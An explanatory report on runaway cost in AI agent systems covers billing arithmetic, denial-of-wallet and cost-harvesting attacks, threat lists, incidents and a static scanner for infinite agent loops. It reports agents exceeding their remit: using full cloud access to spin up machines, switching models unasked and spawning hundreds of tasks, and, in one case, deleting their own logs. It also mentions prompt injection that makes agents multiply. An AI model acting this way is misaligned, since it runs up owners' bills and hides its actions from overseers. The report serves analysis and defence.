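# Resource exhaustion and runaway loops between interacting AI agents

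## How agents work together and what their work costs

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Developers use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers, and they often connect several agents that pass work to one another. Almost every step costs money because model providers charge for both input and output text. Connected agents can therefore keep running up a bill after their work has stopped being useful. This can happen by accident, as when two agents keep replying to each other, or because an attacker has planted text that keeps them running. Computer scientists call it resource exhaustion when a program uses up the processing time, memory or money available to it. How quickly agents exhaust these resources depends on how they work together and how providers bill.

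The host is the ordinary software around the model. It sends the model a request containing the user's task, standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history of the run so far, which together make up the context. The model replies with text or with a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a file. The host carries out the requested action, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. A turn is one model call together with the actions it triggers.

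*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, follows an agent as it fixes some failing tests. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It opens two files on the second turn, and on the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in plain text, which ends the run because the host continues only while the model calls tools. The host does not check whether the job is finished. Anthropic's toolkit also sets no limit on turns or cost unless the developer adds one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle across several toolkits, with a run ending when the task is complete or when it reaches a bound such as a timeout or a budget.

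Toolkits count turns differently. Anthropic's turn limit counts only turns that use a tool, so only three of the four turns in the example above count towards it. OpenAI's *Running agents* uses "turn" for an entire run, from the user's message to the final answer, however many model calls that takes.

### Four ways to combine agents

Agents can pass work to each other by delegation or by handoff. In delegation, one agent gives another a task and either waits for the result or uses it later. In a handoff, one agent passes control of the whole conversation to another and stops taking part.

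A group chat puts several agents into one conversation. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, an orchestrator picks the next speaker by fixed rotation, by a rule in code or by asking another model. After each turn, it sends the reply to all the other agents, so every agent works from the complete history. The chat usually ends after a fixed number of turns. Microsoft's sample chat between a copywriter and a reviewer stops after five, although the reviewer approves the slogan on the fourth and the copywriter only says thank you on the fifth. Developers can also end the chat based on what an agent writes. Another sample stops once the reviewer's latest message contains the word "approve". That rule would end the chat after "I cannot approve this" but let it continue after "looks good to me". The sample also limits the chat to ten turns.

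A handoff suits work that a specialist should take over. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* gives the example of a triage agent that passes a customer to a billing or refund agent, which is then responsible for the reply. The host runs all the agents in a single loop. It calls the current agent's model, runs any tools, switches agents if the model requests a handoff, and repeats. The run ends when the current agent gives a final answer with no tool work left. A handoff doesn't end the run, so the conversation can return to triage if the developer has also let the billing agent hand off to it.

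The alternative in OpenAI's toolkit is to make one agent a tool of another. A research assistant might use a summarizing agent the same way it uses a file search. The summarizer runs its own cycle and returns its answer as a tool result, while the research assistant stays in charge of the final reply. The summarizer's run ends when it produces its answer, but the assistant's run continues until it needs no more tools. The summarizer's whole run counts as a single action within one of the assistant's turns, which complicates any limit on turns.

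Delegation goes further when a lead agent plans the work, starts subagents for the parts, often in parallel, and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which separate subagents check security, test coverage, style and architecture. Each subagent starts with a fresh context that excludes the lead's history, returns only its final response, and then terminates. The lead ends the job by writing the combined answer. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the lead waits until all the requested results are available, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, so one subagent that does not finish can delay the whole job.

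Some products keep the workers running between tasks. The workers in such an agent team take assignments from a shared queue and build up knowledge of their part of the project. A worker doesn't stop when it finishes a task, so someone has to shut it down. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that each active teammate keeps using tokens until it exits or the session ends.

### How providers bill

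A token is the unit in which providers measure text, roughly a short word or part of one. The host sends input tokens to the model, and the model generates output tokens, including any reasoning it writes before its answer. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long-running agent work, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The more capable Claude Fable 5.2 cost twice as much. OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, the same one-to-five ratio. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that output costs more because the model generates it one token at a time, so a 200-token reply takes 200 runs of the model.

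At those prices, output can account for most of the bill in a short session. In Anthropic's example of an hour of coding, 15,000 output tokens cost $0.30 and 50,000 input tokens cost $0.20. In long runs, input makes up more of the bill because each model call has to include the history again. Anthropic describes a small bug fix that took five requests, each containing the entire conversation so far. A typical turn in such a session sends tens of thousands of tokens and gets a few hundred back. OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in a chain of responses again, even when its own server stores the history.

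Prompt caching makes the repetition cheaper. The provider keeps the processed form of a request for a while and charges less for the beginning of the next request if its tokens are exactly the same. For Opus 5.5, reading a million tokens from the cache costs $0.20, a twentieth of the normal input price. Writing a million tokens to the cache costs $5 if they are kept for five minutes and $8 if they are kept for an hour. The discount varies widely by model. Cached input costs a fortieth of the normal price on Fable 5.2 and a tenth on GPT-6 Astra.

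### The cost of a long run

Suppose that the first call sends a starting context of P tokens, and that each call then adds T tokens to the history, made up of the model's reply and the result of its action. The second call sends P + T tokens, the third P + 2T, and call number n sends P + (n−1)T. Since 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N−1) equals N(N−1)/2, the total input over N calls is

N·P + N(N−1)/2·T

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *Persistent Billable State*, their study of malicious tools whose output stays in the history. The term with P grows in proportion to the number of calls, while the term with T grows roughly with the square of that number and makes up nearly the whole bill in a long run.

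If the starting context is P = 2,000 tokens and each call adds T = 500, then 25 calls send 50,000 tokens of starting context and 300 × 500 = 150,000 tokens of resent history, for a total of 200,000. With 250 calls, the starting context accounts for 500,000 tokens and the resent history for 31,125 × 500 = 15,562,500, for a total of 16,062,500. Making ten times as many calls therefore sends about eighty times as many input tokens. The last call sends 126,500 tokens, of which 500 are new.

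Caching changes the price of those tokens and leaves their number alone. In the run of 250 calls, the host pays once to put 126,500 tokens into the cache, and the remaining 15,936,000 are repeats that it reads back at the lower rate. At Anthropic's list prices, with the five-minute cache, the input alone costs:

| | 25 calls | 250 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 200,000 | 16,062,500 |
| Opus 5.5, no caching | $0.80 | $64.25 |
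| Opus 5.5, with caching | $0.11 | $3.82 |
| Fable 5.2, no caching | $1.60 | $128.50 |
| Fable 5.2, with caching | $0.18 | $4.45 |

Caching saves a lot, but cost still grows faster than the number of turns. On Opus 5.5 with caching, ten times the turns costs about 36 times as much, and repeated history makes up more than four fifths of the longer run's input cost. Output adds comparatively little. If the model produces 200 of every 500 new tokens, 250 calls produce 50,000 output tokens, which cost $1.00. Output cost grows only in proportion to the number of calls. Tools can also have their own charges. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, so an agent that searches once every turn adds $2.50 over the same run.

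The cached figures also depend on a steady pace. If an agent wakes up every ten minutes to check on something, its five-minute cache expires between calls. The host then pays the higher storage price on the entire history at every call, and 250 calls on Opus 5.5 cost about $80, more than they would without caching. With the one-hour cache, the same run costs about $4.20.

Real runs are also less even than the example. The starting context is often well above 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's set of tools for operating a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens to every request, or 1.65 million over 250 calls. A single result can also be very large. Anthropic puts a research paper in PDF form at around 125,000 tokens. If an agent opens one on its tenth call and the host keeps it in the history, resending it in the remaining 240 calls adds 30 million tokens, nearly tripling the total. A cheaper model saves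 less than its headline price suggests if the context keeps growing. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens, but $0.50 per million for any request longer than 100,000 tokens. In the example, the 198th call is the first to exceed that length. Without caching, the last 53 calls cost about $3, and the 197 before them about $1.

Hosts can slow the growth in input tokens by trimming the history. Suppose the host keeps the starting context and only the 20 most recent additions. Once the window is full, every call sends 12,000 tokens, so the total rises in a straight line. The 250 calls then need 2,895,000 input tokens. Without caching, these cost $11.58 on Opus 5.5, compared with $64.25 for the full history. With caching, the trimmed run costs more than $9, compared with $3.82 for the full history, because the cache works only if a request matches the previous one from its first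 token, and dropping the oldest item changes everything after the starting context.

Compaction avoids most of this by trimming rarely. The host has the model summarize the conversation, then continues from the summary. If it compacts every 50 calls and each summary takes 1,000 tokens, the 250 calls use about 3.9 million input tokens, including those needed to write the summaries. With caching, they cost about $1.50. Compaction loses detail, and Anthropic warns that a summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation.

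Automatic compaction often comes much later than that, because it is usually meant to keep the run within the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can take in at once. For Opus 5.5 the window is a million tokens. An agent that adds 500 tokens per call needs nearly 2,000 calls to fill it, and by then the host has sent about a billion input tokens, which cost about $4,000 without caching or $205 with it. Claude Code users can set a lower threshold, such as 200,000 tokens. Even with frequent compaction, the total cost keeps rising linearly for as long as the calls continue.

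### The cost of many agents

Subagents are another way to keep the history short. If ten subagents make 25 calls each, they make 250 calls in total, but each subagent starts from a fresh context. Together they send 2 million tokens, and a lead agent that collects ten short reports adds about 50,000. That is roughly an eighth of what one agent would send over 250 calls. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a system of small agents also answered faster than a single agent built on the same model, averaging 7.9 seconds instead of 21.8 despite making more model calls, largely because the small agents' prompts stayed compact.

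A group chat brings no such saving, because every speaker receives the whole conversation. 250 turns use about as much input as 250 turns by one agent, however many participants there are. Caching may also work less well. Anthropic's cache matches a request from the beginning, where the agent's instructions are. Four agents with different instructions therefore cannot share one cached history, so the host has to store every message four times.

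The calculation for subagents holds only if dividing the work leaves the number of calls unchanged, which it usually does not. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that in the company's own tests, systems of several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The agents used the extra tokens to process the same background several times, exchange messages, and summarize results. Anthropic did not publish the tasks behind this range, so it is better as a rough guide than as a multiplier for any particular system. Anthropic also says that agent teams in Claude Code use about 7 times as many tokens as a standard session when the teammates work in plan mode, in which they explore and propose an approach before changing any files.

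People also cite a higher number, 15 times, from a 2025 account by Anthropic that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Its baseline is an ordinary chat with a model. The same account put single agents at about 4 times a chat, so multiple agents would use a little under 4 times as much as a single agent, which fits the later range.

The overhead of using several agents seems to depend heavily on how they communicate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared four arrangements with a single agent and reported the overhead in exchanges between agents rather than tokens. The overhead was 58% for agents that worked independently, 263% for agents that talked directly to one another, 285% for a group with a central coordinator, and 515% for a mixture of central and direct communication. Adding more agents to a given arrangement brings diminishing returns.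 In the experiments of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), adding an agent at first reduced the tokens used per agent, but the saving shrank in larger groups while total token use kept rising.

A multi-agent run won't necessarily use more tokens than a single-agent run. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent runs on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks averaged 121,000 tokens, nearly twice as many as the multi-agent runs. But the two groups had different tasks, and most of the single-agent ones belonged to the type that needed the most tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that splitting up a given task saves tokens, whereas Anthropic's range does describe how splitting up a given task affects token use.

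All these figures concern groups of a more or less settled size. The arithmetic changes if subagents can start subagents of their own. Suppose every agent starts b others, and this continues for d levels below the first agent. The number of agents is then

1 + b + b² + … + b^d

With b = 3 and d = 4, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. Raising b to 5 gives 781. If each agent makes 25 calls, as in the earlier example, the larger tree uses 156 million input tokens, which cost about $625 on Opus 5.5 without caching and $84 with it. The lowest level holds 625 of the 781 agents, so stopping one level earlier would leave only 156. Agents on the same level can work at the same time, so the whole tree might finish in little more time than five short runs, one for each level. A check on any single agent would find only 25 turns and a bill of under a dollar.

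## Denial of service, denial of wallet and accidental overspending

A run that costs $625 may be money well spent, an accident or the result of an attack, depending on what the owner loses and whether anyone meant to cause the loss. A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable to the people entitled to use it. A denial-of-wallet attack harms the victim by running up their bill for services that charge by use. In accidental overspending, a system uses more than its owner meant to pay for, but nobody set out to cause the loss.

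| | What the victim loses | Who pays | Did anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Use of the service | The operator, through lost business, and its users | Yes, an attacker |
| Denial of wallet | Money | Whoever holds the metered account | Yes, an attacker |
| Accidental overspending | Money, and sometimes use of the service too | Whoever holds the metered account | No |

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers, and a normal conversation takes 25 model calls. An attacker could flood the agent with messages until it exceeds the model provider's per-minute limit and the provider refuses further requests. Customers then get no answer, which is a denial of service. A different attacker might write messages that each trigger 250 calls. On Opus 5.5 with caching, the input for a thousand such conversations costs $3,820 instead of $110. Customers still get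 answers, so the shop may not notice the attack until the invoice arrives.

A faulty order database could produce the same $3,820 bill. If every lookup returns an error and the agent keeps retrying, a thousand ordinary customers can cost the shop as much as the attacker did. The invoice would look the same in both cases, so the shop needs the history of the runs, especially the text that set off the repetition, to tell them apart. Even that may not be enough, because a confused customer and an attacker can send the same message.

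The person who runs an agent isn't always the one who pays for it. Under a flat monthly subscription, the provider bears the cost of a runaway agent until the user's allowance runs out, and then the user loses access. Some applications pass the cost on to users by asking for their own API key, the secret code that lets software charge model use to an account. When agents from two companies get stuck in a loop with each other, each company pays for its own agent's model calls and sees only its own bill.

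### From flooded servers to metered models

Denial of service is older than metered computing. A company that owns its server has fixed capacity, and an attacker who fills it with requests keeps everyone else out. The company loses business but doesn't pay more for the server. A cloud provider can add machines automatically when traffic rises and charge the customer for them, so a flood of requests may leave the website running but increase the customer's bill. In 2008 the security specialist Christofer Hoff named this "economic denial of sustainability", meaning that the attacker makes a service too expensive to keep running.

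Serverless computing took metering further by charging for each run of a function. A developer uploads a small function, and the provider runs it whenever a request comes in. Because the developer has no fixed-size server for an attacker to overwhelm, the bill becomes the obvious target. In a 2021 paper, Daniel Kelly, Frank Glavin and Enda Barrett called this threat "denial of wallet" and described it as forced financial exhaustion. They simulated the cost of such attacks and argued that defenses against denial of service could miss them. Those defenses generally look for a surge large enough to overwhelm a system, but an attacker who is after the bill can send a modest stream of requests for weeks.

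Language models make each of those requests far more expensive. Ten requests per second for 30 days is about 26 million requests. Amazon has long charged roughly $17 for a million one-second runs of a serverless function with a gigabyte of memory, so if each request triggered one run, the month would cost the victim about $440. If each request instead triggered one call to Opus 5.5 with 10,000 uncached input tokens, at 4 cents per call, the month would cost just over $1 million.

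A serverless function tends to do about the same amount of work on every request, so an attacker has to send many requests to run up the victim's bill. With an agent, the text of a message can determine whether it makes 25 calls or 250. Limiting the number of messages per customer therefore doesn't limit the cost per customer, and an attacker can do the same damage with much less traffic. The attacker spends almost nothing if a script sends prepared messages, but roughly as much as the victim if a comparable agent keeps the conversation going.

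### When a spending cap stops the service

An owner can cap daily spending, but the cap may only turn a denial of wallet into a denial of service. Suppose the shop has 2,000 normal conversations a day at $0.11 each, or $220 in total, and sets a cap of $500 a day. An attacker who starts just after midnight can use up the cap with only 131 conversations of 250 calls each. The host then refuses further calls, and 2,000 customers get no answer for the rest of the day. Without the cap, the same 131 conversations would have added $500 to the bill, but customers would still have been served.

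Naming an attack after the loss it causes is more useful than naming it after the attacker's intent. The capped case is then a denial of service carried out through the budget, rather than a denial of wallet, even if the attacker was after the shop's money. The attacker probably doesn't know whether the shop has a cap, and the same messages would make an uncapped shop lose money and a capped shop lose customers. Intent therefore can't settle which kind of attack took place, though it still matters for separating attacks from accidents.

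Conversely, a company that tells its cloud provider to add machines whenever traffic rises trades the risk of an outage for the risk of a high bill. Owners therefore choose which loss to risk, often without thinking about it. A shop can probably manage without its support agent for an afternoon, but a hospital that uses an agent to sort urgent messages might prefer a higher bill to an outage.

A separate cap for each customer makes the budget harder to exhaust. If no customer can cost the shop more than $1 a day, an attacker needs 500 accounts to use up the $500. Separate caps for agents also help against accidents. When ten of a company's agents share one budget and one gets stuck, it can use up the money the other nine need. The company then has an outage that no attacker caused, and its bill may look normal.

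### How official threat lists treat it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "model denial of service" in its first list for language-model applications in 2023. The 2025 edition broadened the entry and renamed it "unbounded consumption". According to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the new entry covers denial of wallet as well as legitimate-looking requests that overwhelm a system. It makes sense to group loss of money with loss of availability, because a spending cap that limits the first can cause the second.

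In August 2026, OWASP moved unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth place in its ranking of risks. According to SC Media, the five risks above it are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Prompt injection means planting text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Excessive agency is the risk that an AI system does harm because it has more freedom or access than its job requires.

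OWASP based the new ranking on a vote and on incident records. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the records covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them in some detail. The vote and the records often conflicted. Invicti, which sells security testing, notes that they fully agreed on only one of the ten entries, sensitive information disclosure.

The higher rank is weak evidence that runaway costs have become more common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem, whereas it cited the number of incidents for misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh. Vulnerability databases are also unlikely to include accidental overspending. They mainly list software flaws that other users need to know about,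 and a company whose agent has wasted $50,000 on a bad record has little reason to file an entry.

Invicti describes the 2026 entry as reframed around the resources that reasoning models use up and around cost asymmetry, the gap between what an attacker spends and what the victim spends as a result. The idea of cost asymmetry fits the script that sends cheap messages to an expensive agent. It fits less well when two of a company's own agents keep answering each other, because there is no attacker's spending to compare with the company's.

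A single incident can also fall under several headings. If an attacker hides text in a web page that makes an agent start hundreds of other agents, the method is prompt injection, the permission to start them is excessive agency and the loss is unbounded consumption. Citadelo says OWASP now states that developers can't prevent prompt injection and should design systems assuming the model will be fooled. Telling an agent to limit its spending therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who can give it other instructions.

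OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. It has no entry devoted to cost, although an OWASP catalogue of agent threats from earlier that year had listed "resource overload" separately. The closest entry is "cascading failures", in which a fault in one agent spreads to others. Its warning signs include feedback loops between agents and a single bad decision that triggers many further tasks. An entry on the misuse of tools mentions an agent that repeatedly calls costly services. This list is more relevant to loops between agents than the list for language models, and it doesn't require an attacker. But it includes high bills only as one symptom among many, so a loop that produces correct answers at a ruinous price doesn't fit it well.

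MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Its entry for "cost harvesting" describes an attacker sending useless or computationally expensive requests to raise the victim's running costs. ATLAS lists this separately from denial of service, which is close to the distinction between money and availability. It doesn't cover accidents because every entry describes something an adversary does.

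### Agents that overspent

The incident with the strongest institutional source involved one agent and no attacker. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes the case, drawing on field observations by Google's security consulting business, Mandiant, and its threat researchers. Pogorelec (2026) covers it in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, on the security news site Help Net Security, and Churchill (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had an agent that looked for discrepancies in its accounts and could read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges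 and disrupted live business transactions.

These figures imply more than four calls per second at an average of about $3.30 each, which is a lot for a call to a language model. For Opus 5.5, $3.30 buys more than 800,000 tokens of uncached input, over six times as many as the largest call in the earlier example of a long run. The agent may have used a more expensive model, or the calls may have included other paid services, such as large database queries. The pace also suggests that some calls ran in parallel or that a single decision by the model set off many of them. A limit on the agent's turns might therefore have allowed far more spending than whoever set it would expect.

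Mandiant is a credible source for the case, since it investigates incidents for its clients. But the company involved is unnamed, and Churchill's retelling includes no bill or log. The account is enough to establish that a single agent can accidentally lose a five-figure sum in an hour, but not much about how the loop worked. Churchill, whose own business runs a fleet of agents, argues that the agent was never told what "too far" looked like and that testing for attacks wouldn't have found the fault. The second point seems right, although a test that fed the agent a damaged record might have found it.

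The incident also shows that an agent can cause a loss of money and a loss of availability together. The repeated corrections cost $50,000, and because the agent could write to live systems, they also interfered with transactions. An agent that could only propose changes might have run up the same bill without affecting transactions. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection of AI system failures by the security company Cyera, lists 30 incidents in which an agent's action took a system offline. In some, runaway agent loops brought down services. Others were quite different, such as robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers.

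The bill from the DN42 network is smaller, but the events behind it are much easier to follow. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practice the techniques that connect large parts of the internet. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an agent's attempt to join. On May 9, 2026, the agent posted a public request in the network's registry. It said that its user, JertLinc, wanted an index of the network, and that the work had to be done by the following week, when the user's key for Amazon's cloud expired. It asked an administrator to create its registration because its instructions didn't allow it to write code there. Lan Tian says the members told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

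Later that day, the agent submitted a plan to scan an entire block of internet addresses every hour, at a combined rate of 100 gigabits per second, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026). The block, fd00::/8, contains 2^120 addresses. A connection of that speed can carry about 150 million minimal probes per second, so a single pass would take more than 10^20 years. The scan could never finish, so waiting for it to complete would not have limited the cost.

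InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had full access to its operator's Amazon account and chose to run five large machines, each with 48 virtual processors, along with other services. It then applied its deployment template repeatedly, creating another copy of the whole setup each time. The operator noticed about a day later, when Amazon charged the operator's card $6,531.30. Members of the network estimated that a rented server for $5 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill by about 70%, to $1,894.

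This began as accidental overspending, but *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* reports that members of the network agreed to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's money. Lan Tian's post has sections on "gaslighting" the agent, on wasting its outgoing traffic, for which Amazon charges, and on "tarpits", traps that feed an automated visitor endless material. Any cost the members added on purpose meets the definition of denial of wallet, whether or not it was a justified response to an unwanted scan of their own network. InfoQ's explanation of the bill mentions only what the agent set up, so the members' share may have been small.

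Dated messages and a named witness support the account of the agent's behavior. The evidence for the bill is weaker because the amount comes from the operator. On the first day, one member said in the network's chat that the talk of a deadline and of Amazon sounded like a scam. The later accounts don't confirm that suspicion, but it is a reason to trust the description of the agent more than the exact sum.

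There is much less evidence for a larger reported incident. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that on July 10, 2026, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to check the interface of a software module. According to Cross, Codex started 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and moved on to security, auditing and release work. Cross gives an estimated cost of $78,000 and says the agent deleted most of its own logs.

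If the report is accurate, this is the closest real counterpart to the tree of agents in the earlier arithmetic. As in that example, each task would have looked inexpensive, at about $94 on average. However, Cross's account names neither the user nor the place where the user disclosed the run, and no first-hand account has turned up. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Cross reports that 104 of the tasks logged about 147.9 billion tokens. Even if those tokens accounted for the whole $78,000, they would have cost only about $0.53 per million, roughly half the price of cached input on GPT-6 Astra. The run may have used a cheaper model, or the counters may have counted the same tokens several times.

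Cross's earlier article *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (2026) also gives reason to doubt the outlet. It identifies Lan Tian as the operator of the DN42 agent, although Lan Tian's post quotes the agent naming JertLinc instead. Until the user or OpenAI confirms the Codex run, its figures shouldn't serve as evidence of what such a failure costs.

The article on Codex also shows how loosely people use the terms. It cites the security company Forcepoint for calling this kind of cascade "denial-of-wallet", when one legitimate-looking request triggers hundreds of operations that each stay below the alarm threshold. The description fits the mechanism, but nobody in this case is trying to harm the user, and a reader who takes the term literally will look for an attacker who doesn't exist. Blocking a hostile sender stops an attack, but it doesn't keep an accident from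 happening again when another user makes a similar request.

A large bill can occur without a loop. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs*, reports from Amazon's internal figures that the company spent $1.8 million on a job using Claude that ran 860% over budget and failed. If the overrun was 860% of the planned amount, the budget was about $190,000. Somebody had planned and funded this work, and the company may have kept paying because it still expected a result. This is overspending, but it isn't a runaway loop without evidence that the job was repeating the same steps to no purpose. An agent stuck in a loop on a cheap model may waste only a few dollars overnight and still have the same fault that cost the accounting company $50,000.

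### Bills run up by thieves

In most documented cases of attackers running up large model bills, they used stolen access. InfoQ recounts a case that Tobias Schmidt, a consultant on Amazon's cloud, described on LinkedIn. Attackers took access keys from a server at a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month. They used the keys to call Claude models, running up a $14,000 charge for a single day. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on the cheaper Haiku model and expected to pay less than $100, but its keys allowed full access to Amazon's model service, where every model was available by default.

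Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant, describes underground markets for model credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some companies were charged more than $100,000 in one day. The affected companies were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and worked in finance, retail, technology and transportation.

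Keys for model services attract thieves because they can resell them immediately, according to InfoQ, whereas someone who steals a cloud key to mine cryptocurrency has to set up machines, avoid detection and wait for the coins to add up. Mandiant's report says attackers in this trade run relay servers that offer access to several models through one interface, which lets them pool accounts and share costs.

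The thieves want the model's output, and the victim's expense is a side effect, so these thefts differ from denial of wallet even though the victim's loss arrives as a bill. In forced financial exhaustion, as Kelly and colleagues describe it, the attacker wants the victim to lose money. The agency could end the theft by canceling its keys. The online shop can't stop an attacker who writes to its agent through the public chat window this way, because canceling the agent's access would also shut out its customers.

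OWASP's broader term, unbounded consumption, is useful here because it can cover the loss without specifying a motive. When counting incidents, though, it helps to separate theft, because otherwise a rise in stolen keys would look like a rise in runaway agents, and the two problems share little except the resulting bill. InfoQ treats the agency's loss and the DN42 bill as one pattern because both victims were charged before they received any warning. That is a fair point about cloud billing, but the agency's own software hadn't malfunctioned.

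Leaving aside the Codex story, three of these accounts of overspending by AI systems have a traceable source: the accounting agent, the DN42 scan and Amazon's failed job. No attacker is reported to have started the spending in any of them, and outsiders tried to increase the bill only in the DN42 case. None of the three involved two agents keeping each other busy. Attackers were responsible for the agency's $14,000 charge and the wider trade in stolen access, but they used the victims' accounts directly and didn't need to set agents looping. Companies have little reason to publicize such bills, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence of how often agents run up costs this way.

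## When repetition becomes a runaway loop

Like any agent, the accounting agent that spent $50,000 tried again when it saw that an attempt had failed. Many developers set up this kind of repetition deliberately, so repetition alone is not a fault. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes a loop as a cycle in which an agent acts, tests the result and adjusts its approach until it reaches a specific goal.

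Hou and colleagues call the fault an infinite agentic loop and define it by three conditions. First, the program contains a feedback path, a route by which the output of a model, tool or agent causes the same step to run again. Second, the path reaches an operation that costs money or makes the stored history grow. Third, the path has no effective bound, which is a limit that applies to the whole path and doesn't depend on what a model or tool outputs.

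These conditions describe a program, so they can hold before anyone has run it. Once the program runs, it may enter a runaway loop, in which a feedback path keeps running and consuming resources with no effective bound. A program can have the fault for years without running away if the model happens to stop in time on every run.

### Exits that depend on the model

The main example in the study comes from Bisheng, an open-source platform for building applications on language models. Part of its code calls a model and checks why the reply ended. If it ended with a request for a web search, the code adds the request to the history and calls the model again. The loop stops only when a reply ends for a reason other than a tool request.

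Most runs probably reach that exit. But the model decides when to take it, based on text that may come from a user or a web page. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can only supply ordinary input, such as prompts and documents. Anyone whose input gets the model to keep searching can keep this loop running.

The code also has a "break" statement, which runs when the model requests any tool other than web search. A hurried reader might mistake it for a safeguard, but it exits only the inner loop that goes through the requested tools. The outer loop then calls the model again, and if the history hasn't changed, the model may well make the same request.

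Errors can keep a loop running in the same way. The planner in LiteRAG, another project in the study, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it gets one it can read and accept. It ignores errors and has no limit on attempts. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, so each empty reply makes the next prompt longer.

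A limit can also fail to cover the whole loop. Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per draft, and an evaluator sends drafts back until one passes. Each rejection gives the writer another ten turns, and nothing limits the number of rejections, so the total number of turns is unlimited.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, examine a version of this problem in workflows where a failed step can send work back to an earlier one, which they call a repair. The repaired step needs a fresh allowance of attempts, or it couldn't run again. If each step has its own repair limit, two steps can keep repairing each other forever while both still have credit. The solution is a single count of repair rounds for the whole run, which no repair can reset. With at most R rounds, and a limit of m attempts for each step, the total number of attempts is at most

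(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)

for a workflow of k steps. Four steps with five attempts each and two repair rounds can make at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. An operator can work this out before starting the run, although one attempt may contain many model calls.

The count also has to survive a crash. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the code that reads the count from the run's saved log, their test never finished, because a count held only in memory resets to zero at every restart. They also found six cases in their own work where they had declared a limit but nothing enforced it.

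### Finding the fault in code

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for these faults in Python code without running it. It first identifies the loops, the calls to a model or a tool, the code that adds to the history, and any limits and exits. In Bisheng, it records a loop, a costly model call, a growing list of messages and an exit that depends on the model.

Much of an agent's behavior doesn't appear as an ordinary loop. A developer may register a tool in one file, to be called later by the framework, the toolkit that runs the agents. IAL-Scan therefore has built-in descriptions of how eight frameworks call tools, move between steps and hand over control. It combines these with the extracted facts into a graph of loops, calls and changes to the history, with arrows showing which can lead to which.

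IAL-Scan then searches the graph for cycles, groups of points from which the program can return to where it started. At this stage it ignores exits and limits, since they don't affect whether a cycle exists, only whether it stops. It discards cycles that no agent can reach, cycles that do nothing resource-intensive, and harmless cycles such as code that reads a list of results page by page.

For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan identifies what decides whether it continues. This may be a fixed count, a model's output, a tool's result, an error, something outside the program or a mixture of these. IAL-Scan then checks whether a limit applies to that decision or to the whole cycle. In Bisheng, the exit doesn't count and there is no other limit, so the cycle remains a candidate. Finally, a language model reviews doubtful candidates. It can dismiss a candidate only if the code supports the dismissal,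 and it can't add new ones.

The researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 public repositories containing 33 million lines of Python. IAL-Scan found 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers inspected each of these independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

| Pattern | Confirmed faults | Projects |
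|---|---|---|
| Retries with no limit | 17 | 10 |
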